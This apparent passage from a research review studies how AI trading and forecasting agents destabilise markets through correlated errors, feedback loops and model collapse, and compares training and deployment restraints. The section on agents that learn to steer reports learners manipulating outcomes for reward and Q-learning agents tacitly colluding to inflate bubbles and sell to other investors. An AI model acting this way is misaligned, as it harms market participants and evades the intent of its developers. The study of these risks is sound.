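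The larger the language models' share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value. With no noise traders left, the average gap between the two was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro therefore tracked the true value less closely. Gemini, which tracked it best, placed the largest orders for a given gap.

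A short calculation shows why agreement helps here. Suppose every trader orders k units for each unit of gap between the price and the true value, and each unit of average order moves the price by δ. Each round then multiplies the gap by 1 − δk. Larger orders close the gap faster until δk reaches 1, and above that the price overshoots. But if all the traders believe the value is b lower than it is, the same rule brings the price to b below the true value just as fast.

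In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every trader eight pieces of commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and mixed. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use the lower figure. With the mixed commentary, every order from a language model pushed the price towards its true value. With the false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The pricing error rose with the language models' share and reached five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone.

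This shows that one false message can turn a stabilising population into a destabilising one. It is weaker evidence that the models reason badly in the same way, because the commentary told them what to do. There were only three runs per condition. Each market held copies of a single model, so the correlation measured between different models did not affect the result.

The experiment set the asset's true value independently of its price, so a falling price could not damage the asset, and the commentary didn't respond to the price. In a real panic, falling prices would probably produce more gloomy commentary, which could make the error grow, though traders might also notice a false claim and stop believing it. The experiment varied the share of traders that were language models, but it could not test how their effect on the price grows with their number, because the price rule averages orders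 over all traders.

### A population built on one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the floor to rare failures as well as ordinary errors. In their illustrative simulation of customer-service agents, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover 99% of cases. With 256 agents, the reserve per agent falls to $153 if their faults are independent, but only to $782 if they all run on the same underlying model.

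The main theorem on correlation concerns the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose a fault in the shared model occurs in 3% of cases and causes every agent 1 unit of harm, while individual faults add an average of 0.15 units per agent. The expected harm is 0.18 per agent. In a very large population the individual faults average out, so the worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% with the shared fault and another 2% without it. The average harm per agent in those cases is 0.6 × 1 + 0.15, or 0.75, and adding agents doesn't reduce it.

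A rare shared fault is easy to miss. A record of 50 cases would contain no such fault about 22% of the time, and the agents would then appear independent. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues for measuring how similarly agents encode the market rather than how closely their forecasts agree. Two agents' forecasts may agree for temporary reasons, whereas agents with similar encodings are prone to similar errors, especially under stress.

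Nagaraj and Lee then add feedback by letting each agent's harm rise by a fraction of its peers' average harm. At a fraction of 0.6, this multiplies harm by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, so the worst-case average rises from 0.75 to about 1.9. Without a shared fault, the same feedback raises harm in a large population from 0.15 to 0.375, but harm is the same in every case.

That changes if agents rely on one another more under stress. Suppose the fraction is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in the 3% of cases with stress. Average harm is about 0.17 in normal conditions and 0.375 under stress, even if every agent runs a different model and their individual faults are independent. The agents in this example share no flaw that changing models could remove.

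No one knows whether AI agents behave like this, and Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption a conjecture. They cite a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. The models followed the crowd somewhat more often when told to maximise profit. The experiment did not test how they behave under stress.

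The monograph's numbers are all illustrative, so they show how a floor could arise but do not estimate its size in a real market. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that aggregate data cannot distinguish a shared fault from agents reacting to one another, since both make harm rise and fall together. Telling them apart requires an outside change, such as altering which agents can communicate.

### Whether variety helps

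In an appendix, Ross and colleagues split the remainder of an order into three parts: one common to a family of models, one common to all traders and one specific to each agent. If these make up 40%, 10% and 50% of the variance, a large population of copies of one model has a correlation of 0.5 and counts as two independent agents. Dividing the population evenly among four unrelated families lowers the average correlation to 0.2 and raises the effective number to five. Adding more families cannot raise it above ten, because the part common to all traders remains. In their simulated market, that part arose mainly because all the traders started with the same cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at about the same time.

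Variety in aims can also help. *Emergence from Emergence* (2025) found that participants in a simulated market were worse off when they all had the same attitude to risk or the same time horizon. Cautious and bold traders can both gain by trading with each other, and so can short-term and long-term ones. This finding is about welfare and doesn't show that the varied market was more stable.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type is less problematic than critics suppose. They doubt, for example, that it makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. They reasonably caution against quick analogies with crop failure, but a price depends on the sum of everyone's actions in a way that a single applicant's chances may not. Correlated errors can therefore do more harm in a market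 than in separate decisions about people.

Varied populations can be unstable too. The six-model markets described earlier formed bubbles in about half of their runs. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a simulation of AI wealth advisers, spreading clients across more providers did not reduce market-wide selling. *Financial instability transition under heterogeneous investments and portfolio diversification* (2025) found instability mainly where investment sizes differed greatly, and stability where they were more uniform. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical electricity market in which trend-following, contrarian and manipulative agents produce erratic prices.

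*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Lee had inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek set prices in markets of four firms. Ordinary competition would give a price of 1.33, while a price of 2.05 would maximize the firms' joint profit. Lee tested every market with a single model, every even split between two models, and the mixture of all four, running each 20 times for 200 periods. Lee counted a market as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

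Copies of the same model behaved very much alike. Every Gemini firm in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, although the models' answers were partly random. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price then stayed at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome, but they were all making the same mistake.

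| Market | Runs that settled |
|---|---|
| One model, other than GPT | 52 of 60 |
| Two models, neither of them GPT | 50 of 60 |
| Four GPT firms | 0 of 20 |
| Two GPT firms and two of another model | 6 of 60 |
| One firm of each model | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models made little difference to stability unless GPT was one of them. Every GPT firm was still changing its price after the first 30 periods, on average in 23% of periods. According to Lee, these were small moves towards rivals' prices, which the rivals treated as signals and responded to, so the adjustments rarely ended. Replacing half of the GPT firms with a steadier model rarely helped. Variety can make errors cancel, but because the market responds to every agent, one type that keeps adjusting can be enough to keep prices changing.

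An unsettled market was sometimes better for customers. Markets with one firm run by each model seldom settled, and their average price was 1.41, close to the competitive level. Markets that paired Gemini with Claude settled in all 20 runs, at an average price of about 2.08, slightly above the price that would have maximised the firms' joint profit.

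## Restraints on how agents are trained

Mixing different models did little to stabilise Lee's markets, so developers may have to change how each agent learns. They can make its updates smaller or less frequent, penalise large forecasts, keep old data, or train the agent to account for its own influence. A restraint that stabilises a self-defeating loop may have no effect on a self-fulfilling one, and some restraints fail unless most developers adopt them.

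### Smaller updates

In the arithmetic loop, outcome = 50 + s × forecast, and full retraining sets the next forecast equal to the last outcome. A developer can instead move only part of the way, at a learning rate η:

next forecast = forecast + η × (outcome − forecast)

Putting the formula for the outcome into this update gives

next forecast = 50η + [1 − η(1 − s)] × forecast

The forecast that would come true is still f* = 50/(1 − s), because the update is zero when forecast and outcome agree. But each turn now multiplies the distance from f* by 1 − η(1 − s) instead of s.

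| Learning rate η | Multiplier when s = −1.2 | Multiplier when s = 1.2 | Rounds for the distance to double when s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 0.978 | 1.002 | 347 |

With s = −1.2 and a learning rate of η = 0.5, a first forecast of 60 is followed by forecasts of 19, 23.1 and 22.7, the last of which equals f* to one decimal place. The swings die out at any learning rate below 2/2.2, or about 0.91.

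With s = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2η, which exceeds one for every positive learning rate, so a small rate only delays the runaway. At η = 0.01 and weekly retraining, the distance takes almost seven years to double. That leaves time to intervene, but several calm months are weak evidence that the loop is stable. Small updates also slow a self-fulfilling loop that would have settled anyway. At s = 0.9, cutting the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 raises the multiplier from 0.9 to 0.99, and the loop takes about ten times as many rounds to settle.

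*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this limit. Below the one-learner threshold, εβ/γ < 1, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the stable model. At or above the threshold, it can fail for every sequence of positive step sizes, though this is a worst-case result. Because ε has no sign, both columns of the table count as 1.2. A developer who knows only that the loop is above the threshold therefore can't tell whether smaller updates will help.

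In a self-defeating loop, a few agents that learn more slowly can stabilize the whole group. Suppose ten learners with equal influence together produce s = −1.2. If three of them halve their learning rate from 1 to 0.5, the swings die out for all ten. If only two do so, the swings still grow, but by about 4% a round instead of 20%. Those two also make errors about a third smaller than the other eight do, which gives the others a reason to copy them. If the group grows to 25 learners, the swings no longer die out even when every learner uses a rate of 0.5. This limit on group size is a simple counterpart of the carrying capacity in Piliouras and Yu's chaos theorem.

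### Less frequent deployment

A developer can update a model without deploying it, and only deployment affects the outcomes being forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate the difference with forecasts of travel time. Suppose a trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute the forecast rises above 30 deters enough drivers to save half a minute. The stable forecast for a rainy day is then 38 minutes. Under "greedy" deployment, the developer updates the model after every trip and deploys the new version immediately. Under "lazy" deployment, the developer records many trips under one forecast before replacing it.

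Below the threshold, both greedy and lazy deployment converge. With greedy deployment, the bound on the remaining error after k deployments shrinks in proportion to 1/k. With lazy deployment, it can shrink in proportion to 1/k², for example if the developer collects data roughly in proportion to k^2.2 in the kth interval between deployments. The tenth interval would then need about 160 times as much data as the first. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when forecasts had weak effects, and lazy deployment did better when the effects were strong.

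These results are about loops that settle anyway. Waiting between deployments doesn't weaken the feedback in a loop that fails to settle, and it can cancel the benefit of small updates. On the same data, m updates at rate η have the same effect as one update at rate 1 − (1 − η)^m. In the loop with s = −1.2 and η = 0.5, a developer who deploys after every update gets a multiplier of −0.1. Deploying after every third update gives −0.925, and deploying after every fourth gives −1.06, which makes the swings grow again. A developer who deploys rarely therefore also has to limit how far the model moves between deployments.

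Waiting mainly helps with noise and delay. A larger sample averages out unusual trips, and drivers have time to respond to the current forecast before the developer measures the result. In a runaway loop, waiting only slows the divergence. With s = 1.2 and full retraining, each deployment increases the distance from f* by 20%, whether the next one comes after a week or a year.

The world may also change for unrelated reasons while the developer waits. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives regret bounds for both schedules that depend on how far the stable model moves over time. For greedy deployment, the bound guarantees that average regret vanishes if those movements shrink fast enough, but it gives no such guarantee for a market that keeps changing.

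### Regularization

A penalty on large forecasts can stop a self-fulfilling runaway. Regularization adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the model's parameters. In the arithmetic loop the forecast is the only parameter, so the developer could minimise

(outcome − forecast)² + 0.5 × forecast²

With the penalty, the best forecast is the outcome divided by 1.5. When outcome = 50 + 1.2 × forecast, the gain falls from 1.2 to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. A first forecast of 60 is followed by 81, 98 and 112, and the forecasts settle at about 167. In the one-learner theorem, the penalty raises the curvature γ from 2 to 3 and leaves β at 2.

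At a forecast of 167, however, the outcome is 250. The forecast is 83 too low in every round, and more data won't correct it, because the penalty causes the error. The next table shows what happens with weaker and stronger penalties.

| Outcome divided by | Gain | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Error as share of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 250 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 167 | 250 | 83 | 33% |
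| 2 | 0.6 | 62.5 | 125 | 62.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 28 | 83 | 56 | 67% |

A weak penalty lets the outcome grow very large before it settles, while a strong one limits the outcome but makes the forecast inaccurate. Smaller updates avoid this trade-off in a self-defeating loop because the forecast settles at f* with no lasting error.

The lasting error also gives each agent an incentive to abandon the penalty. Suppose twelve forecasters each raise the outcome by 0.1 per unit of forecast, and all of them divide their forecasts by 1.5. Any one of them could improve its score by fitting the outcome exactly.

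| Forecasters that drop the penalty | Outcome | Error of each forecaster that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 83 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 |
| 3 | 500 | 167 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 6 | runs away | – |

Once the loop settles, a forecaster that has dropped the penalty has no error. Each forecaster that drops it increases the error of those that keep it, which gives them a stronger reason to drop it too. When the sixth does so, the gain returns to one. Learners that made smaller updates in a self-defeating loop scored better than the others, but forecasters that keep the penalty score worse, so developers who compete on accuracy are unlikely to keep it voluntarily.

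### Keeping original data

Models that generate text or images can lose quality when they train repeatedly on material that models produced, a related problem called model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), models trained this way tend to overfit common patterns and get worse at rare or difficult cases.

This loop differs from the earlier ones because the model's output doesn't change the facts it is meant to learn. The problem is that noise accumulates, since a model trained only on its predecessor's output copies the predecessor's errors and adds some of its own. The loop therefore has a gain of one, and nothing corrects the errors.

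Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the consequences for linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. Each round, the fitted rule generates a new dataset as large as the first. If E₁ is the error of the first model, the error after n rounds is

old data replaced: n × E₁

old data kept: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁

When developers keep all the data, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the model 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645) times E₁, the squared error after the first round. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times E₁ if each dataset replaces the last, but only 1.63 times E₁ if the data accumulate. If each round instead uses a larger dataset that comes entirely from the latest model,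 the error grows more slowly than with fixed-size replacement but still without limit.

The bound shows that generated data do limited harm in this setting, but not that they help, since the sum is never below one and the first model remains the most accurate. Ten times as much original data would have cut the error to roughly a tenth.

The experiments broadly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The models got worse when model-written stories replaced the existing ones each round, but did as well or better when the new stories were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so a stable source doesn't have to be human. In a test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the old data was kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

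Other results are less encouraging. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist when real and synthetic data are mixed, and it suggests that fresh real data may be necessary in every round. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a bounded error as success, but someone who compares it with the error from the same amount of real data could still call it a failure.

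### Models that train on each other's output

The web contains output from many models, so a developer who collects new data from it will also train on competitors' output. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, studied developers who each keep some original data and add a pool of text from everyone's models. In their linear theory, the error settles under fairly mild conditions as long as original data keep some weight, but grows every round if generated data replace the original data entirely.

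Moderate sharing can even make the models more accurate, because each model's output carries information from private data that the others never saw. Vu and colleagues tuned three copies of a small language model on different sets of science and mathematics questions, then retrained them for 15 rounds. When half of the data came from the shared pool, the models improved on each other's subjects. One model's loss on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2, the level of the model that specialised in it. But the models' performance also became more alike. If trading agents learned from each other in this way, each could improve while their errors became more correlated.

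One developer's good data may not be enough to keep its model from collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) describes a network with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A stable source in this network is either real data or a model that no longer changes. The paper proves that, in a wide class of statistical models, a model collapses exactly when it learns, directly or through others, from a model that no stable source reaches.

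For example, suppose models A, B and C train only on one another, while D trains on real data and on C's output. A, B and C collapse because their errors accumulate without correction. D collapses too, however large its share of real data, as long as it keeps taking a fixed share from C. Conversely, a model trained entirely on synthetic data is safe if the source of that data has a sound supply of its own. A single new connection can determine whether models collapse. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a frozen model keeps a whole network from collapsing, but every model that learns collapses once the frozen one starts training on a neighbour's output.

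"Collapse" here means that, as training continues, the error grows without limit compared with what the same amount of real data would give. This growth could be very slow. If a tenth of D's data comes from C, only about a hundredth of C's squared error carries over to D, and the damage might take hundreds of rounds to show.

Variety among the models may slow the decline. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models, pooled the models' output, and retrained them on equal shares of the pool. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but four models did best on average over ten rounds. Having several models still helped when Hodel and West replaced 10% of the generated text with real text in every round.

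Each of the 16 models trained on a sixteenth of the text, so it took fewer update steps per round than the single model did. That alone could have slowed the drift, and it may explain some of the benefit.

### Old data in a forecasting loop

Old data are a less reliable anchor for training when forecasts change what they forecast. Old market prices, for example, describe how people behaved under old forecasts, whereas the original text in model collapse stays correct.

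Refitting to all past outcomes with equal weight is the same as using a learning rate of 1/t in round t. In the arithmetic loop, this stops the swings at s = −1.2. But at s = 1.2 the distance from f* still grows, roughly in proportion to t^0.2, so it doubles each time the history becomes 32 times as long.

Giving original data a fixed weight can stop the runaway, but at a price. Suppose the developer has records from before anyone acted on the forecasts, when the outcome was 50, and gives them a third of the weight in every round. The next forecast is then

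50/3 + (2/3) × (50 + 1.2 × forecast) = 50 + 0.8 × forecast

The gain is 0.8 and the forecast settles at 250, but the outcome is 350, a lasting error of 100. The old records have acted as a penalty, giving the same gain as dividing by 1.5 but an even larger lasting error. A developer also may not have such records, since few markets have a period when nobody acted on forecasts.

### Agents that count their own influence

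Developers could train an agent to anticipate the effects of its forecasts or actions instead of restraining it. They would look for a performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest error on the data as changed by the model's own use.

A simple way to do this is by experiment. Take a single forecaster with s = 1.2, limited to forecasts between 0 and 1,000. A forecast of 60 leads to an outcome of 122 and an error of 62. A forecast of 61 leads to 123.2 and an error of 62.2. Ordinary retraining would raise the forecast to 122, but the comparison shows that a lower forecast has less error. Lowering it as far as possible gives a forecast of 0, where the outcome and the error are both 50. Retraining would instead have raised the forecast to the limit of 1,000, where the error is 250.

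In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) developed a method of this kind for agents that act over many steps. It compares the total reward from slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and uses the differences to choose the next policy. Earlier methods were designed to find a stable policy, which can remain a fixed distance from the optimal one however long training continues.

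The method uses a regularizer that rewards the agent for acting randomly, and the "optimal" policy is the one that maximizes the reward including this bonus. If the regularizer is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response, the method gets as close to that optimum as required in a reasonable number of steps. If it isn't, the guarantee weakens as the environment becomes more responsive. As with penalised forecasts, a more responsive environment requires a stronger regularizer, which pulls the result further from what the developer wanted.

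As with the hundred small farms, accounting for one's own influence does little to stabilize a loop that many agents share. Suppose twelve forecasters share a loop, and each forecast shifts the outcome by 0.1 per unit. Each forecaster chooses the forecast that will be correct after its own effect, but takes the other eleven forecasts, whose combined effect is 1.1 per unit, as given. The gain is then 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, so the loop runs away slightly faster than it does with ordinary retraining.

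### When an agent learns to steer

The single forecaster above reduced its error by forecasting 0, a value it would know to be wrong. This worked because a low forecast holds the outcome down. People might welcome that if the outcome were a measure of panic, but not if it were the price of their homes. Performative optimality rewards steering the outcome equally in both cases.

Agents can acquire this tendency even if nobody trains them to consider their influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners meant to optimize only immediate results. The paper's basic test resembles a prisoner's dilemma played against one's future self. One action gives a higher reward now but lowers the next reward, and a learner that ignores its effect on the future should choose it.

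Adding an outer loop of selection to training led some learners to give up the immediate gain. The loop ran several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best, which favoured learners whose earlier actions had made their later situations easier. In a simulated recommendation service, learners under strong selection of this kind improved their scores partly by changing which users they served and what those users liked.

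Ordinary product development can act as such an outer loop. In the opening share-price example, the accurate forecast of 75% had a higher average error than the exaggerated forecast of 83.3%. A company that tried both and kept the one with the lower error would choose the forecaster that steers the outcome, even though neither model represented its own influence.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two simulation studies by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji that used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation. In the first, the agents only reacted to past results. They learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits up and made prices less informative. When the market had little noise, each agent held back because aggressive trading by one provoked aggressive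 trading by the others. When it had a lot of noise, they held back because they had learned to avoid aggressive trades after a few unlucky losses.

The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gave the agents a planning component that anticipates how present actions affect later conditions. A few informed speculators trade alongside arbitrageurs with limited means and positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When good news raises the asset's price, the speculators buy together to push it above its true value. The feedback investors then buy too, and the speculators sell to them at the inflated price, which falls back towards the true value. The scheme works in reverse after bad news.

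Such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would profit by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that departed from the scheme. The agents nevertheless overcame both obstacles without communicating, by learning rules that tied their trades to whether the price had crossed certain levels. Dou reports that they converged on this behaviour when feedback trading was strong.

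The finding shows that better foresight can destabilize a market, contrary to the usual hope that it will calm one. Trend-followers already amplify a self-fulfilling loop, and here they also make it profitable for an agent that understands the loop to start it. Retraining had no flaw to correct, because the agents were good at the task their developers had set.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to real markets. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents avoid a common weakness of experiments on people, because the agents can't tell a laboratory from the field. That may be true when the experiment is a table of payoffs, but several language models recognised the 2008 share-market experiment from its instructions. Real feedback investors who kept losing money to speculators might also change their strategy or leave, which would remove the scheme's source of profit.

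Krueger and colleagues found a remedy for hidden incentives in their tests. They moved learners between parallel copies of the environment, so each learner faced the consequences of another's actions and gained nothing by trying to shape its own future. Learners that had failed the basic test then passed it. A developer could train trading agents this way in simulated markets, but a live market has no second copy, and an agent that keeps learning there could recover the incentive. A firm would also have to accept lower profits from an agent that had lost its most lucrative strategy.

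## Restraints on how agents are deployed

A firm that retrains its agent to give up a profitable strategy loses the whole profit, while the calmer market benefits everyone who trades there. The same problem applies to limits on what an agent may do while running, such as how fast it may sell or how much it may borrow.

Suppose a restraint costs each firm that adopts it 1, and each adoption reduces losses across the market by 10, spread equally over 100 firms. A firm that adopts it alone gets back only 0.1. If all 100 adopt it, each pays 1 and gains 10. But any one of them would do better by dropping out, because it would keep 9.9 of the benefit and pay nothing. Economists call this a collective-action problem. A firm would adopt the restraint by itself only if it expected to receive more than a tenth of the benefit from its own adoption.

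### When selling slowly pays

Some restraints avoid this problem. Suppose ten funds each have 100 to sell, every 100 sold lowers the price by 1%, and a fund sells at the average price of the day. The funds can sell everything in one day or spread the sales evenly over five. The table shows how far below the starting price a fund sells on average, depending on how much of the price drop is reversed by new buyers each night.

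| What the funds do | Buyers reverse 5% of the fall | Buyers reverse all of it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten spread their sales | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| One sells at once, nine spread (result for the one) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| All ten sell at once | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| One spreads, nine sell at once (result for the one) | 7.7% | 1.0% |

If buyers return slowly, each fund does better by selling immediately, whatever the others do. All ten therefore sell at 5.0% below the starting price, although they could have sold at 4.6% below it if they had all spread out their sales. If buyers return overnight, each fund does better by spreading out its sales, whatever the others do, so nobody has to enforce it. Buyers tend to withdraw in a crisis, so funds that choose to sell slowly in normal times may stop doing so when slow selling is most needed.

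### A simulated market for AI advice

Saurabh Kohli tested several restraints in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation of AI wealth advice. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 shares every day, adjusts the client's portfolio and trades. The agents follow programmed rules, and Kohli took many of the model's numbers from outside data. The outside shocks are blocks of real daily returns on large American shares from 1990 to 2022. Clients are divided among AI providers in proportion to chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of usage. The correlation between providers' views comes from the error floor that Ross and colleagues measured.

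Many agents also have an automatic risk limit. Half have a volatility target, which cuts the client's shareholdings when estimated volatility rises above a set level. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves the client's shareholdings once the client has lost 15%. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves, and the agents carry out every trade the same day.

Kohli's main measure is a tail loss, the five-day fall in the share index caused by the agents' own trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The loss rose roughly with the square root of adoption, so four times as many agents caused about twice the loss. (Another set of runs at 5% adoption gave 1.95%, so the levels are less certain than the trend.) The AI agents' losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times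 those caused by an older kind of automated adviser, which held the same views but reviewed each client about once a month on staggered dates.

Ordinary volatility barely rose, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who monitored only volatility would have missed the danger.

Kohli then compared restraints at 5% adoption, using the same shocks and clients each time. The breaker in the table limits the agents to 10% of a day's trading volume once their combined trading passes 20%.

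| Restraint | Change in tail loss | Change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | +0.2% | +0.03 points |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
| Varied risk limits | −52% | −0.02 points |
| Breaker | −35% | 0.00 points |
| Varied limits, spread trades and breaker together | −63% | +0.36 points |

The breaker restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on 0.7% when combined with the other two restraints. Together, the three restraints reduced tail losses by 59–70% under each of 14 alternative assumptions. The gain for clients was less dependable. Estimates in those runs ranged from a loss of about 1 point a year to a gain of 2.7 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

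The best restraint depended on the type of risk limit. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the targets reduced the tail loss by 65% and spreading the trades reduced it by 19%. When every agent had a drawdown control, spreading the trades reduced the tail loss by 34%, while varying the controls had no clear effect.

Making providers equal in size did not help the index because the agents' views are mainly about which shares to prefer. An agent that likes one share sells another to buy it, so even a view that all clients hold moves money between shares within the market. A risk limit, by contrast, makes agents sell everything at once. Provider variety did help when a single provider misread the news. The same misreading lowered the index by 1.05% when it affected the provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers.

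### How far the rules decide the results

Kohli built the square-root price impact seen in real markets into the simulation's pricing rule for the agents' unabsorbed trades, so the result adds little to the evidence for square-root impact. When price impact was instead proportional to trading and every agent had a risk limit, the tail loss rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as adoption went from 5% to 20%.

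The square-root rule is also why Kohli found no level of adoption that caused runaway selling. Each further sale moves the price less than the one before, so a spiral weakens as it grows. Even under the proportional rule, Kohli estimated the gain of the loop between prices and selling at no more than 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%. Most of the tail loss therefore came from agents selling together in response to the same shock rather than from feedback. This result depends on buyers staying in the market. When Kohli let price impact rise up to threefold under stress, prices in one of three simulated markets collapsed completely. The three restraints together prevented the collapse.

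Requiring varied limits helps less if the limits already differ. Kohli set each volatility target at 20% a year times the client's planned proportion of shares. A client with half the planned proportion of shares has about half the volatility and half the target, so almost every target takes effect when market volatility passes 20%. Real firms' limits are probably less uniform already, so a rule requiring variety would likely achieve less than a 52% reduction.

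Using agents from different providers was unlikely to help, because a client's risk limit works the same way whichever provider supplies the agent. The result might differ if the language models themselves decided when to sell.

Kohli also tested each restraint with every agent adopting it, so the gains for clients don't show what a single firm would gain by adopting one alone. His simulated buyers absorb only 5% of outstanding sales a day. This is the slow case in the earlier table, where a fund that alone spreads its sales does worst. A firm might well vary its limit voluntarily, since a slightly tighter one would let it sell before the others. But if many firms reasoned that way, their limits could bunch together again at a lower level. No firm could run the breaker alone, because it depends on all the agents' total trading.

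### How many agents turn a fall into a crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) let language models make the selling decision. They asked three models what each would do with 300 shares after price changes of different sizes, when the position was newly bought and when it had lost 3%. They then simulated agents that bought and sold at the measured frequencies. Each agent decided once every four minutes, and an agent that sold usually sold everything.

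DeepSeek-v4-flash often sold after large falls once its position was losing money. Gemini-3.5-flash sometimes did the same but often bought when a new position fell in value. GPT-5.6-luna never traded on price changes alone.

In one test, an outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which by itself lowered the price by 2.6%. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash. The sale caused a crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents in the market and in 94% with 300. With Gemini agents, it caused a crash in 58% of runs with 600 agents and in 92% with 800. The GPT agents did not deepen the fall at any number tested.

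The threshold follows from how fast the other traders buy. In the simulation they buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below its true value of $100, so at $95 they buy 400 a second. The outside seller supplies 200 of these, and the agents have to supply the other 200 to hold the price at $95. Over one four-minute cycle that comes to 48,000 shares, or 160 agents selling 300 each. Not every agent sells in the same cycle, which would help explain why crashes became common between 200 and 300 agents.

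With twice as much buying, the same calculation gives a threshold of 480 agents, and 400 DeepSeek agents in such a market deepened the fall only from 1.3% to 2.2%. The threshold therefore applies to one thinly traded share, not to markets in general. It is also imprecise, because Wang and Saxena had only nine answers from each model for each situation. When they resampled those answers, the crash rate with 300 DeepSeek agents ranged from 40% to 100%.

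Variety among models reduced the fall in price when Wang and Saxena simulated a larger outside sale. Without agents, the sale lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the Flash Crash of 2010. The price fell by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, but by 12.8% with an even mixture of the three models. The third of the mixed agents that followed the GPT model didn't sell. Variety is useful if some of the models respond differently to a fall, and we can't tell whether they do from providers' market shares.

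### Stopping an agent and selling its position

Wang and Saxena tested several controls on the same large fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 17.3% |
| Agents, with the pause that US exchanges apply to large shares | 12.9% |
| Agents, with an automatic freeze on their new orders | 9.2% |
| Agents, each of which stops trading after losing 3% of a full position | 9.2% |

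The exchange pauses trading when the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5% above and below its average over the previous five minutes. Trading paused twice in a typical run, but the agents' orders waited in the queue and went through afterwards. The pause had no effect on the smaller sale, where the price fell 6.7% with agents. Because the average falls along with the price, a decline spread over several minutes may never reach the edge of the band.

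The automatic freeze takes effect when the price falls unusually far within a minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. But when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, they sold into the fall sooner and deepened it to 35.9%.

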